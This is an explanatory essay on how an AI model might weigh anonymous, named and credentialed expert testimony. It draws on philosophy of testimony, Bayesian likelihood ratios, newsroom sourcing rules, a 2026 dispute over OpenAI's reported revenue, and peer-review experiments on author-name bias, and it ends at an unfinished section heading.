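# How an AI Should Weigh Anonymous, Named and Credentialed Expert Opinion

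## What an expert's statement is evidence of

People ask language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, many questions on which experts disagree. To answer or to summarize the dispute, a model has to decide how much weight to give each expert's statement. Some statements are anonymous, some come from named people or people with titles, and some include reasoning that a reader can check. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how strong another person's word is as evidence. Journalists have rules for whom to quote and how, and researchers have recently begun to test how language models respond to whether a source is named, has a title or gives reasoning.

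Suppose it is disputed whether a new blood-pressure drug is safe for the elderly, and a model searching for an answer finds four statements. In a newspaper story, an unnamed "senior researcher" warns that older patients should avoid the drug. A blogger writing under her own name calculates from the published trial figures, showing each step, that patients over 75 faint twice as often on the new drug as on an older one. A professor of cardiology tells an interviewer that the drug is safe at any age but gives no reasons. A health website also calls it safe and cites a journal paper.

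All four are testimony, which in philosophy means a statement, sworn or not, that someone else takes as a reason to believe what it says. The blogger's case is mixed. A reader who redoes her sum no longer has to rely on her for the arithmetic, but still has to rely on whoever ran the trial for the figures. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge. They disagree about how and when it becomes one.

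### Whether trust needs a reason

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown them that the facts usually match the reports. Confidence in a report should therefore depend on how reliable such reports have been. Hume wrote that it should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. The more unusual the reported fact, the weaker the report is as evidence.

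Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the modern version, in which a hearer may believe a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and those reasons don't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no unrebutted evidence that the statement is false or the speaker unreliable.

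The reductionist rule that testimony cannot be its own support is hard to satisfy. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's must first check Bill's, perhaps by asking Carly, and so on without end or in a circle. People also don't have time to confirm much of medicine or history first-hand. Some reductionists reply that a hearer only needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, for example, you can go and look. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has almost no such reasons, and still seems right to follow the directions.

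Non-reductionists such as Coady conclude that a hearer may trust what people say by default, unless there is some reason for doubt. The position goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, who compared trust in testimony with trust in the senses in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Reid held that people naturally tend to accept what others tell them. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes this tendency as unlimited in children and meeting resistance only as they grow up. The standard objection is that default trust permits gullibility. A reader who finds an anonymous blogger's post on an arbitrary website may have no evidence against it and no reason to believe it, yet a default right to trust would allow belief. A language model that reads the open web encounters such posts routinely. One compromise, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, requires the hearer to have enough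 reason to make reliance not irrational and the speaker to be reliable in fact.

*Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) uses a mathematical model to compare simple rules of trust, such as believing the apparent majority or believing whatever an expert endorses. In the model, each researcher tests one pill on patients and shares data with colleagues who study the same pill, but can learn about other pills only by asking people what they believe. The rules' reliability depended on how often people garbled each other's messages and on whether specialists talked mostly within their own field. A language model reads both specialist journals and public forums, and a default that works well among a journal's readers could therefore do badly on a forum.

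Neither camp's principle is enough to settle the drug dispute. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that default trust doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because a hearer may have a default right to believe each of them but cannot believe both. Which one to believe depends on what the hearer finds out about them. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car, eyes closed, while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. It is reasonable for the driver to believe the speaker until the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

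### How far one statement should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how much such facts about a speaker matter. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Suppose an expert asserts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 80/20, or 4. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs this kind of updating, then gives:

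odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

A model that gave the drug a 50% chance of being safe, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, when this expert calls it safe. For a claim that starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same statement raises the odds only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. This illustrates Hume's point that testimony is less convincing when the fact it reports is unusual.

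The ratio depends on how often an expert endorses false claims as well as how often she endorses true ones. Suppose the professor endorses 95% of the drugs that are safe for the elderly and 80% of those that are not. Her ratio is only about 1.2, so her endorsement raises an even chance that a drug is safe to 54%. Suppose the unnamed researcher seldom speaks up, and warns against 20% of dangerous drugs and 2% of safe ones. He misses most of the dangerous drugs, but his warning is ten times as probable if the drug is dangerous, so it lowers an even chance of safety to 9%. If the two reached their views independently, their statements together lower an even chance of safety to about 11%. These figures are invented, and the practical difficulty is that hardly anyone knows the real ones.

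The weight of an expert's statement as evidence also depends on how it reached the reader. If each of 1,000 cardiologists has a 1% chance of disliking a safe drug, about ten will dislike it, and a reporter looking for a critic will find one. The reader then learns only that a critic exists, which was almost certain whether or not the drug was safe.

Language models generally treat a report as weaker evidence than a known fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of an everyday hypothesis with and without an extra sentence, which human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening it. The sentence was presented either as something the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that". Across 15 model configurations, the extra sentence moved the probability in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. In 13 of the 15, the movement was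 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller with the hearsay wording. Jhang doesn't say whether that discount is the right size, since the annotators marked only directions. In several configurations, the hearsay wording also made the probability move the wrong way more often. This looks like a mistake, because a speaker's unreliability is a reason to move the probability less, but not to reverse the direction unless the speaker is more likely to say a thing when it is false.

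### The novice and the two experts

A layperson cannot estimate an expert's ratio by marking the expert's answers, since that would take the very knowledge the layperson lacks. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem: how can someone with no usable opinions of their own in a field justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe? He calls a statement esoteric when its truth is out of the novice's reach, and exoteric when the novice can find it out. Much of what experts argue from is esoteric. The novice therefore needs evidence about the experts themselves, and Goldman lists five kinds:

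- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- agreement by other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including the appraisals behind credentials (public signs of expertise such as degrees, licences and posts);
- interests and biases that might bend an expert's judgment on the question;
- track record, meaning how often an expert's past checkable statements proved right.

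In the drug dispute, the blogger supplies an argument and the professor holds an academic post. The unnamed researcher gives the reader almost nothing on the list, though the reporter may know much more. A model would have to look up whether other cardiologists agree, who pays the professor's consulting fees, and how these people's earlier judgments turned out.

Goldman thinks an expert's interests are often among the easier things to find out, and he cites a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs by Friedberg and colleagues (1999). It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their better drugs, so the gap does not prove the company-sponsored analyses wrong. But because 95% of those analyses avoided an unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little from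 hearing only that one of them did, and would learn much more from hearing that one reached an unfavourable conclusion.

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outdoors there will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that the novice lacks, and the novice can recognize this without acquiring that knowledge. Goldman admits that novices rarely have the chance to check track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the past accuracy of two expert witnesses.

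Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's but doubts that these can help anyone who doesn't already know whom to trust. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a genuine expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views somewhat independently, but scientists rightly rely on one another all the time, and judging how much reliance is too much takes knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that the criteria extend trust from sources a person already believes to new ones, so they help people find good sources only if they started with good ones.

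That seems right about debating skill, and mostly right about head counts. It has less force where anyone can see the outcome, as with a predicted eclipse. Drug safety falls in between, because harm to elderly patients shows up slowly and in statistics. A novice who wants to check the professor's record therefore ends up trusting whoever keeps the statistics.

### How a language model's position differs

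A language model often has only the text of an expert's statement. It cannot ask a professor why she thinks a drug is safe, as a patient can, or call a researcher back, as a reporter can. It also cannot hear the hesitation that Hume considered a reason for suspicion.

Its initial trust also comes from text. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that a model that answers at once, without step-by-step reasoning, typically has not weighed the evidence. Its answer is based on what people wrote in training documents that fit the context and resemble the sources behind truthful answers in later training. Such a model is close to Levy's novice, because training determined which sources it trusts and it trusts a new source for resembling them. According to the same essay, when a model reasons explicitly before answering, that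 reasoning is more likely to determine the answer.

In other respects a model is far better placed than a layperson. It has read widely in cardiology, as in most fields, and it can use a track record when someone supplies one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested six models. When judging new forecasts, they favoured a forecaster with 18 correct calls out of 20 over one with 10, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

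In some fields, an AI can also check an expert's work. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes between what a model inherits and what can correct it now. A model that works from text alone inherits the results of other people's measuring, arguing and correcting, but new discoveries can't change its answers once training ends. Document search, calculators, code that the model writes and runs, and programs that check proofs can all reveal new errors. Each helps only with the tasks it is relevant to, and only if the check does not repeat the original mistake. A model that answers the same question five times and keeps the most common answer has tested whether it is consistent, not whether it is correct.

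Goldman's distinction applies to AI models because he defines "esoteric" relative to a person's position. The blogger's arithmetic is exoteric for a model that can run code, since the model can redo it and check whether the fainting rate doubles. With a search tool, the model can also open the paper that the health website cites and find out whether the trial enrolled anyone over 75, but it cannot run its own trial. The professor endorses the claim without giving reasons, so the model can evaluate only the professor. A model may therefore be competent to judge some statements in a single answer while being a novice about others.

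Whether the model should give its own judgment or report someone else's depends on the question. If a user asks "Is the drug safe for my father?", the model should use the likelihood ratios to form its own view. If the user asks "What does the professor think?", it should report that she thinks the drug is safe, even if the blogger has shown otherwise. Models can confuse these tasks. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), which varied the wording of the stated belief across 18 verbs, describes models that fact-check a claim when asked only whether the user believes it. A model could also make the opposite mistake, by accurately reporting four opinions to the father's family without saying whether the drug is safe for him.

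## Anonymous sources and the rules journalists apply to them

The "senior researcher" who warned against the blood-pressure drug is an anonymous source, meaning that the reader does not learn his identity. The reporter may have known him for ten years, or may have found his remark in an unsigned email. People use "anonymous" for both situations and several others, and a statement's weight as evidence depends on which one it is.

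### What "anonymous" can mean

A health website that writes "experts say the drug is safe" makes an unattributed claim, one credited to no identifiable source. The writer may have interviewed six cardiologists, read one abstract or half-remembered a headline. *A Guide For Teaching Sourcing Literacy Through Annotations* (Vincent, 2025), which has students mark up the sources in news stories, lists "unnamed group of people" separately from "anonymous source". Language models tend to prefer attributed claims to unattributed ones, but "experts say" has the grammatical form of an attribution without identifying a source.

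In most news stories with an anonymous source, the reporter knows who the source is but the reader doesn't. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* adds that at least one editor usually knows too. Someone has therefore had the chance to ask about the source's job and how they got their information. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink* calls these people confidential sources and reserves "anonymous" for cases like an unmarked package, where the reporter doesn't know the sender either and can judge only the contents.

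People who write under a pseudonym can still build a track record. William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published his statistical papers as "Student", and statisticians could judge each new paper partly by the earlier ones. A forum user who has written about drug trials under one handle for eight years also has a record that anyone can look up. A model may learn more from that record than from the name of a professor with no public predictions. The models in Guan's forecasting experiment favoured the forecaster with the better record, and a handle is enough to link a person to a record. The link is weaker than with a legal name because one person can run several handles and abandon the ones that did badly.

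A pseudonym that a reporter invents for a single story has no history. Ashford-Grooms (2025) explains that NPR, the American public radio network, never uses them because they are made up and it wants to report only facts. NPR sometimes uses a first name, a middle name or an initial, after the same vetting as for a source who gives no name.

A claim can also lose its attribution before it reaches the model. Suppose the cardiology professor tells an interviewer that the drug is safe, a website turns this into "doctors consider the drug safe", and a search tool returns two sentences from the website. The professor's name is still one or two links away, so the model should look for it before discounting the claim. Without the name, the model may also count the interview and the website as two opinions when both come from the professor. Models can also drop names themselves, for example when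 they condense long research notes and keep the claims but not who made them.

### What newsrooms require

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, allows anonymous material on three conditions (AP, 2024). The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. It must be unavailable on any other terms. The source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A news manager must approve each use, and AP's 2009 rules also required the manager to know who the source was.

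AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, an explanation for the public, adds that the agency routinely looks for more than one independent source before it uses anonymous material. The agency also bars reporters from citing unnamed "diplomats" or "analysts" for views they could easily get from someone on the record, and from quoting social media posts when nobody knows who really wrote them. The rule on social media posts would exclude the forum user with the eight-year history.

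The news agency Reuters relies more on its staff's judgment. Its *Standards & Values* tells journalists to press sources to go on the record and, when that fails, to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Track record and motive are also on Goldman's list of evidence about experts, but here the reporter can see them and the reader cannot. Reuters runs a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when a trusted source has direct knowledge, and such stories need special authorisation. The source's agreement is with Reuters, not the individual reporter, so a supervisor with good editorial grounds can ask for the name. An earlier handbook, Reuters (2015), called anonymous sources the weakest kind. *Standards & Values* is milder and prefers a named source "in most circumstances".

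The New York Times uses anonymous sources only for newsworthy, credible information it cannot report another way, and at least one editor must know the source's identity. The code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, reserves anonymity for people who may face danger, retribution or other harm and who have information nobody else can supply. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends that the source and journalist both understand the terms of the agreement before the source says anything.

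The rules also cover what to tell readers about a source. AP asks reporters to describe the source as specifically as is safe, for example as "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions", and to give the source's motive when it is relevant. If a story depends on leaked documents, the reporter must explain, as far as possible, how they were obtained. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. The BBC's 2019 editorial guidelines asked journalists to tell the audience what they could about an anonymous source without misleading anyone about the source's status. NPR and the Society of Professional Journalists want readers to be told why a source is anonymous. Ashford-Grooms cites a woman in Arizona who asked NPR not to use her name because she has no legal status in the United States and fears deportation.

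By these standards "senior researcher" is a poor description. The reader can't tell from it whether the man works on this drug, a rival's drug or something unrelated, or what would happen to him if the paper printed his name. A model can treat a vague description as weak evidence against the source, since a reporter with a better one would normally have used it. The evidence is only weak because a precise description may be enough to identify someone in a small field.

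These are rules for staff, and a reader can seldom verify that a particular story followed them. AP's conditions also apply only to AP's own reporting. A site with no such rules may rewrite an AP story and keep the words "an unnamed official" but cut everything that indicated the official's position.

### Information but not opinion

AP bans anonymous opinion and publicly states no exceptions. It tells people it interviews that it will quote them anonymously only on matters of fact, not on their opinions. Reuters has nearly the same rule, allowing opinion in a news story only when it is authoritative and comes from a named source.

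The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* explains why anonymous opinions are less useful than anonymous information. Information from an unnamed person has some value if it is true, and a reporter can look for documents or other people to confirm it. An opinion can't be confirmed this way, and its value depends on who holds it, which anonymity hides.

Newspapers do not always observe the distinction. In Poynter's *Romenesko Letters*, the journalism professor Adam Penenberg pointed to a column about the former reporter Jose Vargas by the Washington Post's own ombudsman, who handles readers' complaints. The column described Vargas as a relentless self-promoter whom many colleagues distrusted, and cited unnamed editors as saying he needed constant watching. A reader who never worked in that newsroom cannot tell whether this was a common view or the grudge of two people.

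In the drug example, the rule would keep the unnamed researcher's warning out of an AP story, because "older patients should avoid it" is an opinion. If he had said instead that four patients over 75 collapsed during the trial and that the company left them out of the published paper, he would have been giving information. The reporter could then ask for the trial's safety records or find a second investigator, and AP could print the claim with a manager's approval.

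This suggests that a language model should separate an anonymous expert's factual claims from their opinions. It should look up the claims, and give an unsupported opinion little weight unless the outlet has described the expert well enough to show that they know the subject.

The line between information and opinion is less clear than the rules imply, though. "The trial was too small to detect a rise in fainting" is an expert judgment, and an editor might well class it as opinion, but anyone with the number of patients and a little statistics can check it without relying on who said it. A revenue forecast looks like information because it is a number, but it is a guess. The important distinction for a model is whether it can check the statement, and editors' categories only approximate that.

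The rule also doesn't imply that anonymous opinion is worthless. An editor either publishes a statement or doesn't, and has to consider fairness to the people under attack, the risk of a libel suit and the paper's reputation. A model forming a belief can give the statement a small weight without presenting it as a finding.

### What the missing name costs

How small the weight should be depends on how likely it is that the quote comes from a real expert who means it. Take the earlier expert with a likelihood ratio of 4, who asserts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Now suppose the claim arrives as an anonymous quote, and the reader thinks there is an even chance that the quote carries no information. The speaker may know nothing about the subject, or the writer may have garbled the remark. An uninformative quote is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, say half the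 time either way. Then:

probability of the quote if the claim is true = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

probability of the quote if the claim is false = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

The ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. This raises a 50% belief to 65%, while the same words from the known expert would raise it to 80%. The probabilities have to be averaged before the ratio is taken. Averaging the two ratios, 4 and 1, gives 2.5, which overstates the evidence because most of the quotes a reader would see when the claim is false are uninformative.

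Doubt about a source's identity most reduces the weight of testimony from the best experts. If there is an even chance that a quote is noise, no more reliable than a coin flip, its likelihood ratio is at most 0.75/0.25, or 3, even if the expert is infallible. A model that seriously doubts that an unnamed source is "one of the world's leading cardiologists" therefore gains little from that description.

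An anonymous quote is weaker evidence if it might come from a press officer who would praise the drug whatever the facts were than if it might come from someone answering at random. If there is an even chance that the source is someone like this press officer, the quote has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the belief in the claim to 60%. This is why both agencies tell journalists to consider the source's motive.

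Vetting has the opposite effect. If an outlet's checks make it 90% likely that the quote comes from a genuine expert, and otherwise the quote is no more reliable than a coin toss, the ratio rises back to about 3.3 and the belief to 77%. With a 10% chance of a genuine expert, which may be generous for "experts say" on an unfamiliar website, the belief reaches only 53%. AP's habit of seeking a second independent source also helps. Two independent anonymous quotes, each with a ratio of 1.9, together give about 3.4, which is nearly as good as one known expert. If the second source got the claim from the first, the ratio stays at 1.9.

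All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has published how often anonymous quotes turn out to be baseless. The calculations still show that a flat discount for anonymity would be a mistake, because the same missing name can make a difference of 3 points or 27.

### How readers respond

Researchers have measured how readers respond to unnamed sources, not how they should respond. In *Anonymous sources hurt credibility of news stories across cultures*, an experiment with 620 Americans and Chinese, Pjesivac and Rui (2014) found that readers in both countries considered stories with anonymous sources less credible than stories with identified ones. Sternadori and Thorson (2009) reached the conclusion in their title, *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*. However, a 2019 experiment found little main effect of naming the source, so the penalty seems to depend on the story, the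 readers or how the story describes the source.

None of these experiments can show whether readers discounted anonymous sources by the right amount, because credibility ratings measure trust rather than accuracy. If a model has learned from human writing to trust unnamed sources somewhat less, it has probably learned which way to adjust but not by how much.

People are less hostile to anonymous sourcing than the ratings might suggest. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of American adults thought anonymous sources were acceptable only in special cases, and fewer than a fifth thought they were never acceptable. The majority view is close to the newsroom rules. AP treats anonymous sourcing as a matter of public trust, and in explaining its position it cites a poll in which only 17% of Americans judged the news media very accurate.

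### Accountability and protection

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *Anonymous Assertions* (2013) that hearers have less right to take a statement on trust when the speaker is anonymous. When a known person's statement proves false, the hearer can complain and other people can lower their opinion of the speaker. Both sides know this beforehand, so the speaker has a reason to be careful and the hearer has a reason to rely on that care. Anonymous speakers can be careless without being blamed, and hearers know this.

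Karen Frost-Arnold, also a philosopher, in effect replies to this argument in *Trustworthiness and Truth* (2014), which is about the internet. She argues that making people answer for what they write can hold back true beliefs and keep errors from coming to light, because those who would face punishment or harassment for speaking don't share corrections that only they could have made.

AP's explanation contains a version of each argument. AP says that anonymous sources exposed Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and that whistleblowers could lose their jobs, freedom or lives. It also complains about paid spokespeople who find it inconvenient to give their names even for official information. AP tells its journalists to push back against such requests for anonymity, and to leave the information out if necessary.

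The two philosophers are largely answering different questions, and both can be right. Suppose a drug company's employees would know if its drug were dangerous. If they have to give their names, the chance that one of them raises an alarm is 5% when the drug is dangerous and 0.5% when it is not. If they can stay anonymous, the chances are 40% and 10%. A named alarm is therefore 10 times as likely when the drug is dangerous as when it is not, while an anonymous alarm is only 4 times as likely, so Goldberg is right that the named alarm deserves more trust. But a dangerous drug goes unreported 95% of the time when employees must give their names, compared with 60% when they can stay anonymous. Silence is also stronger evidence that the drug is safe when employees can speak anonymously. If the chance of danger was 50% beforehand, silence lowers it to 40%, compared with 49% when names are required.

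Goldberg's point applies when a model is weighing one statement it already has. Frost-Arnold's matters when the model interprets an absence of criticism, because if critics at the company lose their jobs, the fact that nobody there has criticized the drug under their own name is poor evidence that it is safe.

Goldberg's argument also has less force against a confidential source than against a stranger online, because the outlet that publishes the source's claims is accountable for them. Reuters tells its journalists that "we alone are responsible" for the accuracy of what unnamed sources provide. A reporter can stop using a source who gives false information, and readers can trust the outlet less after a false story. A model can also check how often the outlet's anonymously sourced stories have proved accurate. When "experts say" appears on an unsigned page, readers can't identify anyone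 to hold accountable for the claim.

### OpenAI's $70 billion

A case from the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply any of this. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors were following its annualized revenue, which is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The number changed by $20 billion in nine days:

- On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that the figure was nearing $70 billion. The story credited "sources familiar with the financials". Other outlets repeated the number, including The Next Web, which cited Axios.
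- On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the figure had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September.
- The same day Reuters also put it at almost $50 billion, in a story that the Utah broadcaster KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. It relied on one "person familiar with the matter".
- Axios published a correction that day as well. In it, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, again relied on unnamed sources to explain where the $70 billion came from.
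- On 9 October, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter for a forecast that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

The correction moved markets, according to the headline of Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. But both the original $70 billion figure and the corrected $50 billion figure came from unnamed people, so a model that simply marked down anonymous sources would have marked down both.

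The unnamed sources also disagreed about who had produced the larger number. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects the accounts. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Financial Times traced it to investors who wanted a direct comparison with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's communications told The Information, a technology news site, that the reports stemmed from a single investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualized figure had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

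If The Information's source is right, the $70 billion was an estimate presented as information, which fails AP's first condition. "Familiar with the financials" could describe an OpenAI accountant or an investor with a spreadsheet, and only the accountant would have the direct knowledge that AP and Reuters ask for. An investor might also gain from a high figure. The first Axios story doesn't indicate whom the sources worked for, why they wanted anonymity or what they stood to gain. Reuters's story of 8 October omits the same details about its own source.

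The only outside expert named in either Axios story is Francine McKenna, an accounting professor. She explained that if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. McKenna needed no inside knowledge to say this, and readers can check it against the accounting rules. Her explanation makes it credible that the two methods produce different revenue figures, but it doesn't show that the difference is $20 billion.

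The gap between $50 billion and $70 billion is hard to explain from commissions alone. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of the sales made through them. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, and all of its $50 billion came through them, recording the full price would raise the total only to about $60 billion. The total reaches $70 billion only if OpenAI's partners keep far more than 16%, or if OpenAI leaves some of their sales out of its $50 billion entirely, as Reuters reported it does with sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

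The number could also have been calculated from OpenAI's annualized revenue, which Bloomberg and The Information reported in August had passed $40 billion. The Information later reported that this figure included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Applying Friar's 70% growth to $40 billion gives $68 billion. This is a guess about one investor's arithmetic, but it would explain why the first Axios story paired growth of "more than 70%" with a total of almost $70 billion.

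A model could have checked the two totals against a firmer figure, OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, which Reuters puts at $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion a year. Growth of 70% from there gives about $46 billion, or somewhat more if sales were still rising when the quarter ended, which is consistent with the $50 billion total. To reach $70 billion after growing 70%, OpenAI would have needed revenue of about $41 billion a year at the end of June, about 50% more than its quarterly revenue implied.

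In December, Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, again based on unnamed sources, that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. But by then several newsrooms had been reporting that number for two months, and it was consistent with the quarterly revenue. A model that had read only the stories from late September would still give $70 billion, and if it had dropped the words "sources familiar with the financials", its user would have no sign that the figure needed checking.

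## What a name adds to a statement

Suppose the newspaper had printed the "senior researcher's" name, and neither its readers nor a model had come across it before. The warning about the blood-pressure drug would be the same, but a model with a search tool could now look for the man's staff page, other places where he gave the warning, his earlier statements about drugs, and any company that pays him. He could complain in public if the reporter had misquoted him. He would also have a reputation to lose, which is Goldberg's reason for trusting named speakers more.

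An unfamiliar name often provides much less than this. The blogger's name may confirm that she exists and wrote the post, but she may have no earlier predictions to check. If her sum is wrong, few people will notice, and she may have no professional reputation to damage. The forum user with the eight-year-old handle, by contrast, has a long record but no confirmed identity. Some names are so common that a search finds a dozen people and doesn't show which of them spoke.

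Fame affects both what people believe before they look anything up and what a language model can remember. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a quotation, using the number of Google results as a rough measure of the author's fame. The models were more accurate about famous authors, and the link was strongest in the best models. Without a search tool, a model can therefore confirm a celebrity's remark more easily than an obscure cardiologist's, regardless of which of them is right.

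### One paper under three names

To measure the effect of a name, researchers need to vary it while keeping the content the same. They can do this in peer review, where journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a paper before publication, because reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. In *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, Bucchi retells an old story from the sociologist Robert Merton in which a name was varied by accident. Someone left the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name off a manuscript, and a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank. The committee accepted the same manuscript once it learned that Rayleigh had written it.

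Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this deliberately. They used a new finance paper by two economists at the same institute: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. (Both men are also co-authors of the experiment.) A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name, and never both. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody, so the author's identity could not influence who agreed to take part. They recommended:

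| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name instead of no name roughly tripled the odds that they would recommend something other than rejection, and showing them Inoua's name halved those odds. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave more favorable answers to specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions, although every reviewer had the same data and conclusions.

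The paper therefore did worse under an unknown name than under no name. One explanation is that a reviewer who sees no name has to allow for the chance that the author is distinguished, and an unfamiliar name removes most of that chance. But if every author were either as distinguished as Smith or as little known as Inoua, a 48.2% rejection rate would imply that reviewers gave the anonymous paper a 40% chance of being by a Smith. Most economists fall between the two, so the figures aren't contradictory, but they suggest that reviewers took Inoua's name as a bad sign, not just as the absence of a good one.

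"Vernon Smith" is also a familiar kind of English name and "Sabiou Inoua" is not, so comparing only these two authors can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of the kind of name. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who could see names were less favourable to Asian first authors than to white ones.

Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named no author. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who accepted an anonymous invitation and then found his name on the manuscript. This narrowed the gap enough that Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. The result for the unknown author is therefore less secure than the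 result for the famous one, and both come from one paper at one journal.

### Five hundred papers

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe an experiment on 500 papers at a computer-science conference on web search. They randomly split the reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and institutions and a group that did not. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group, though a few reviews never arrived. The researchers then estimated how much the author information changed the odds of a favourable review, after allowing for the blind reviewers' scores for the same paper.

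A famous author, defined as someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference, multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63. An author from a top university multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have had a 25% chance, a famous author would raise it to about 35%, and an author from one of those companies to about 41%. Average scores hardly differed between the two groups of reviewers, so the names mainly changed which papers the reviewers liked rather than how many.

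Some of this may not be an effect of the name. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names may have bid for papers by authors whose earlier work they liked. The adjustment for quality is also imperfect. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (correlation 0.38), so their scores can miss real differences in quality. If famous authors wrote better papers on average, the estimated effect of fame would include part of that difference. *The role of author identities in peer review* refers readers to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

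Most other trials had similar results. In one that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Okike and colleagues sent 256 reviewers an invented study attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the 119 who responded liked it better when they could see the names. Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 papers to the journals that had published them, using false names and made-up institutions. Three were recognized, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine. That result is less informative than it looks, because nobody resubmitted the papers under the original names for comparison and reviewers disagree a great deal anyway.

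The effect varies, however. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, whose title states its finding on conference abstracts, cites an experiment in which 899 public-health professors each rated four abstracts. The professors were more willing to pass along one of the four when its authors appeared to come from a rich country, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. *The present and future of peer review*, an overview of the research, calls such biases highly sensitive to context.

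### Models as reviewers

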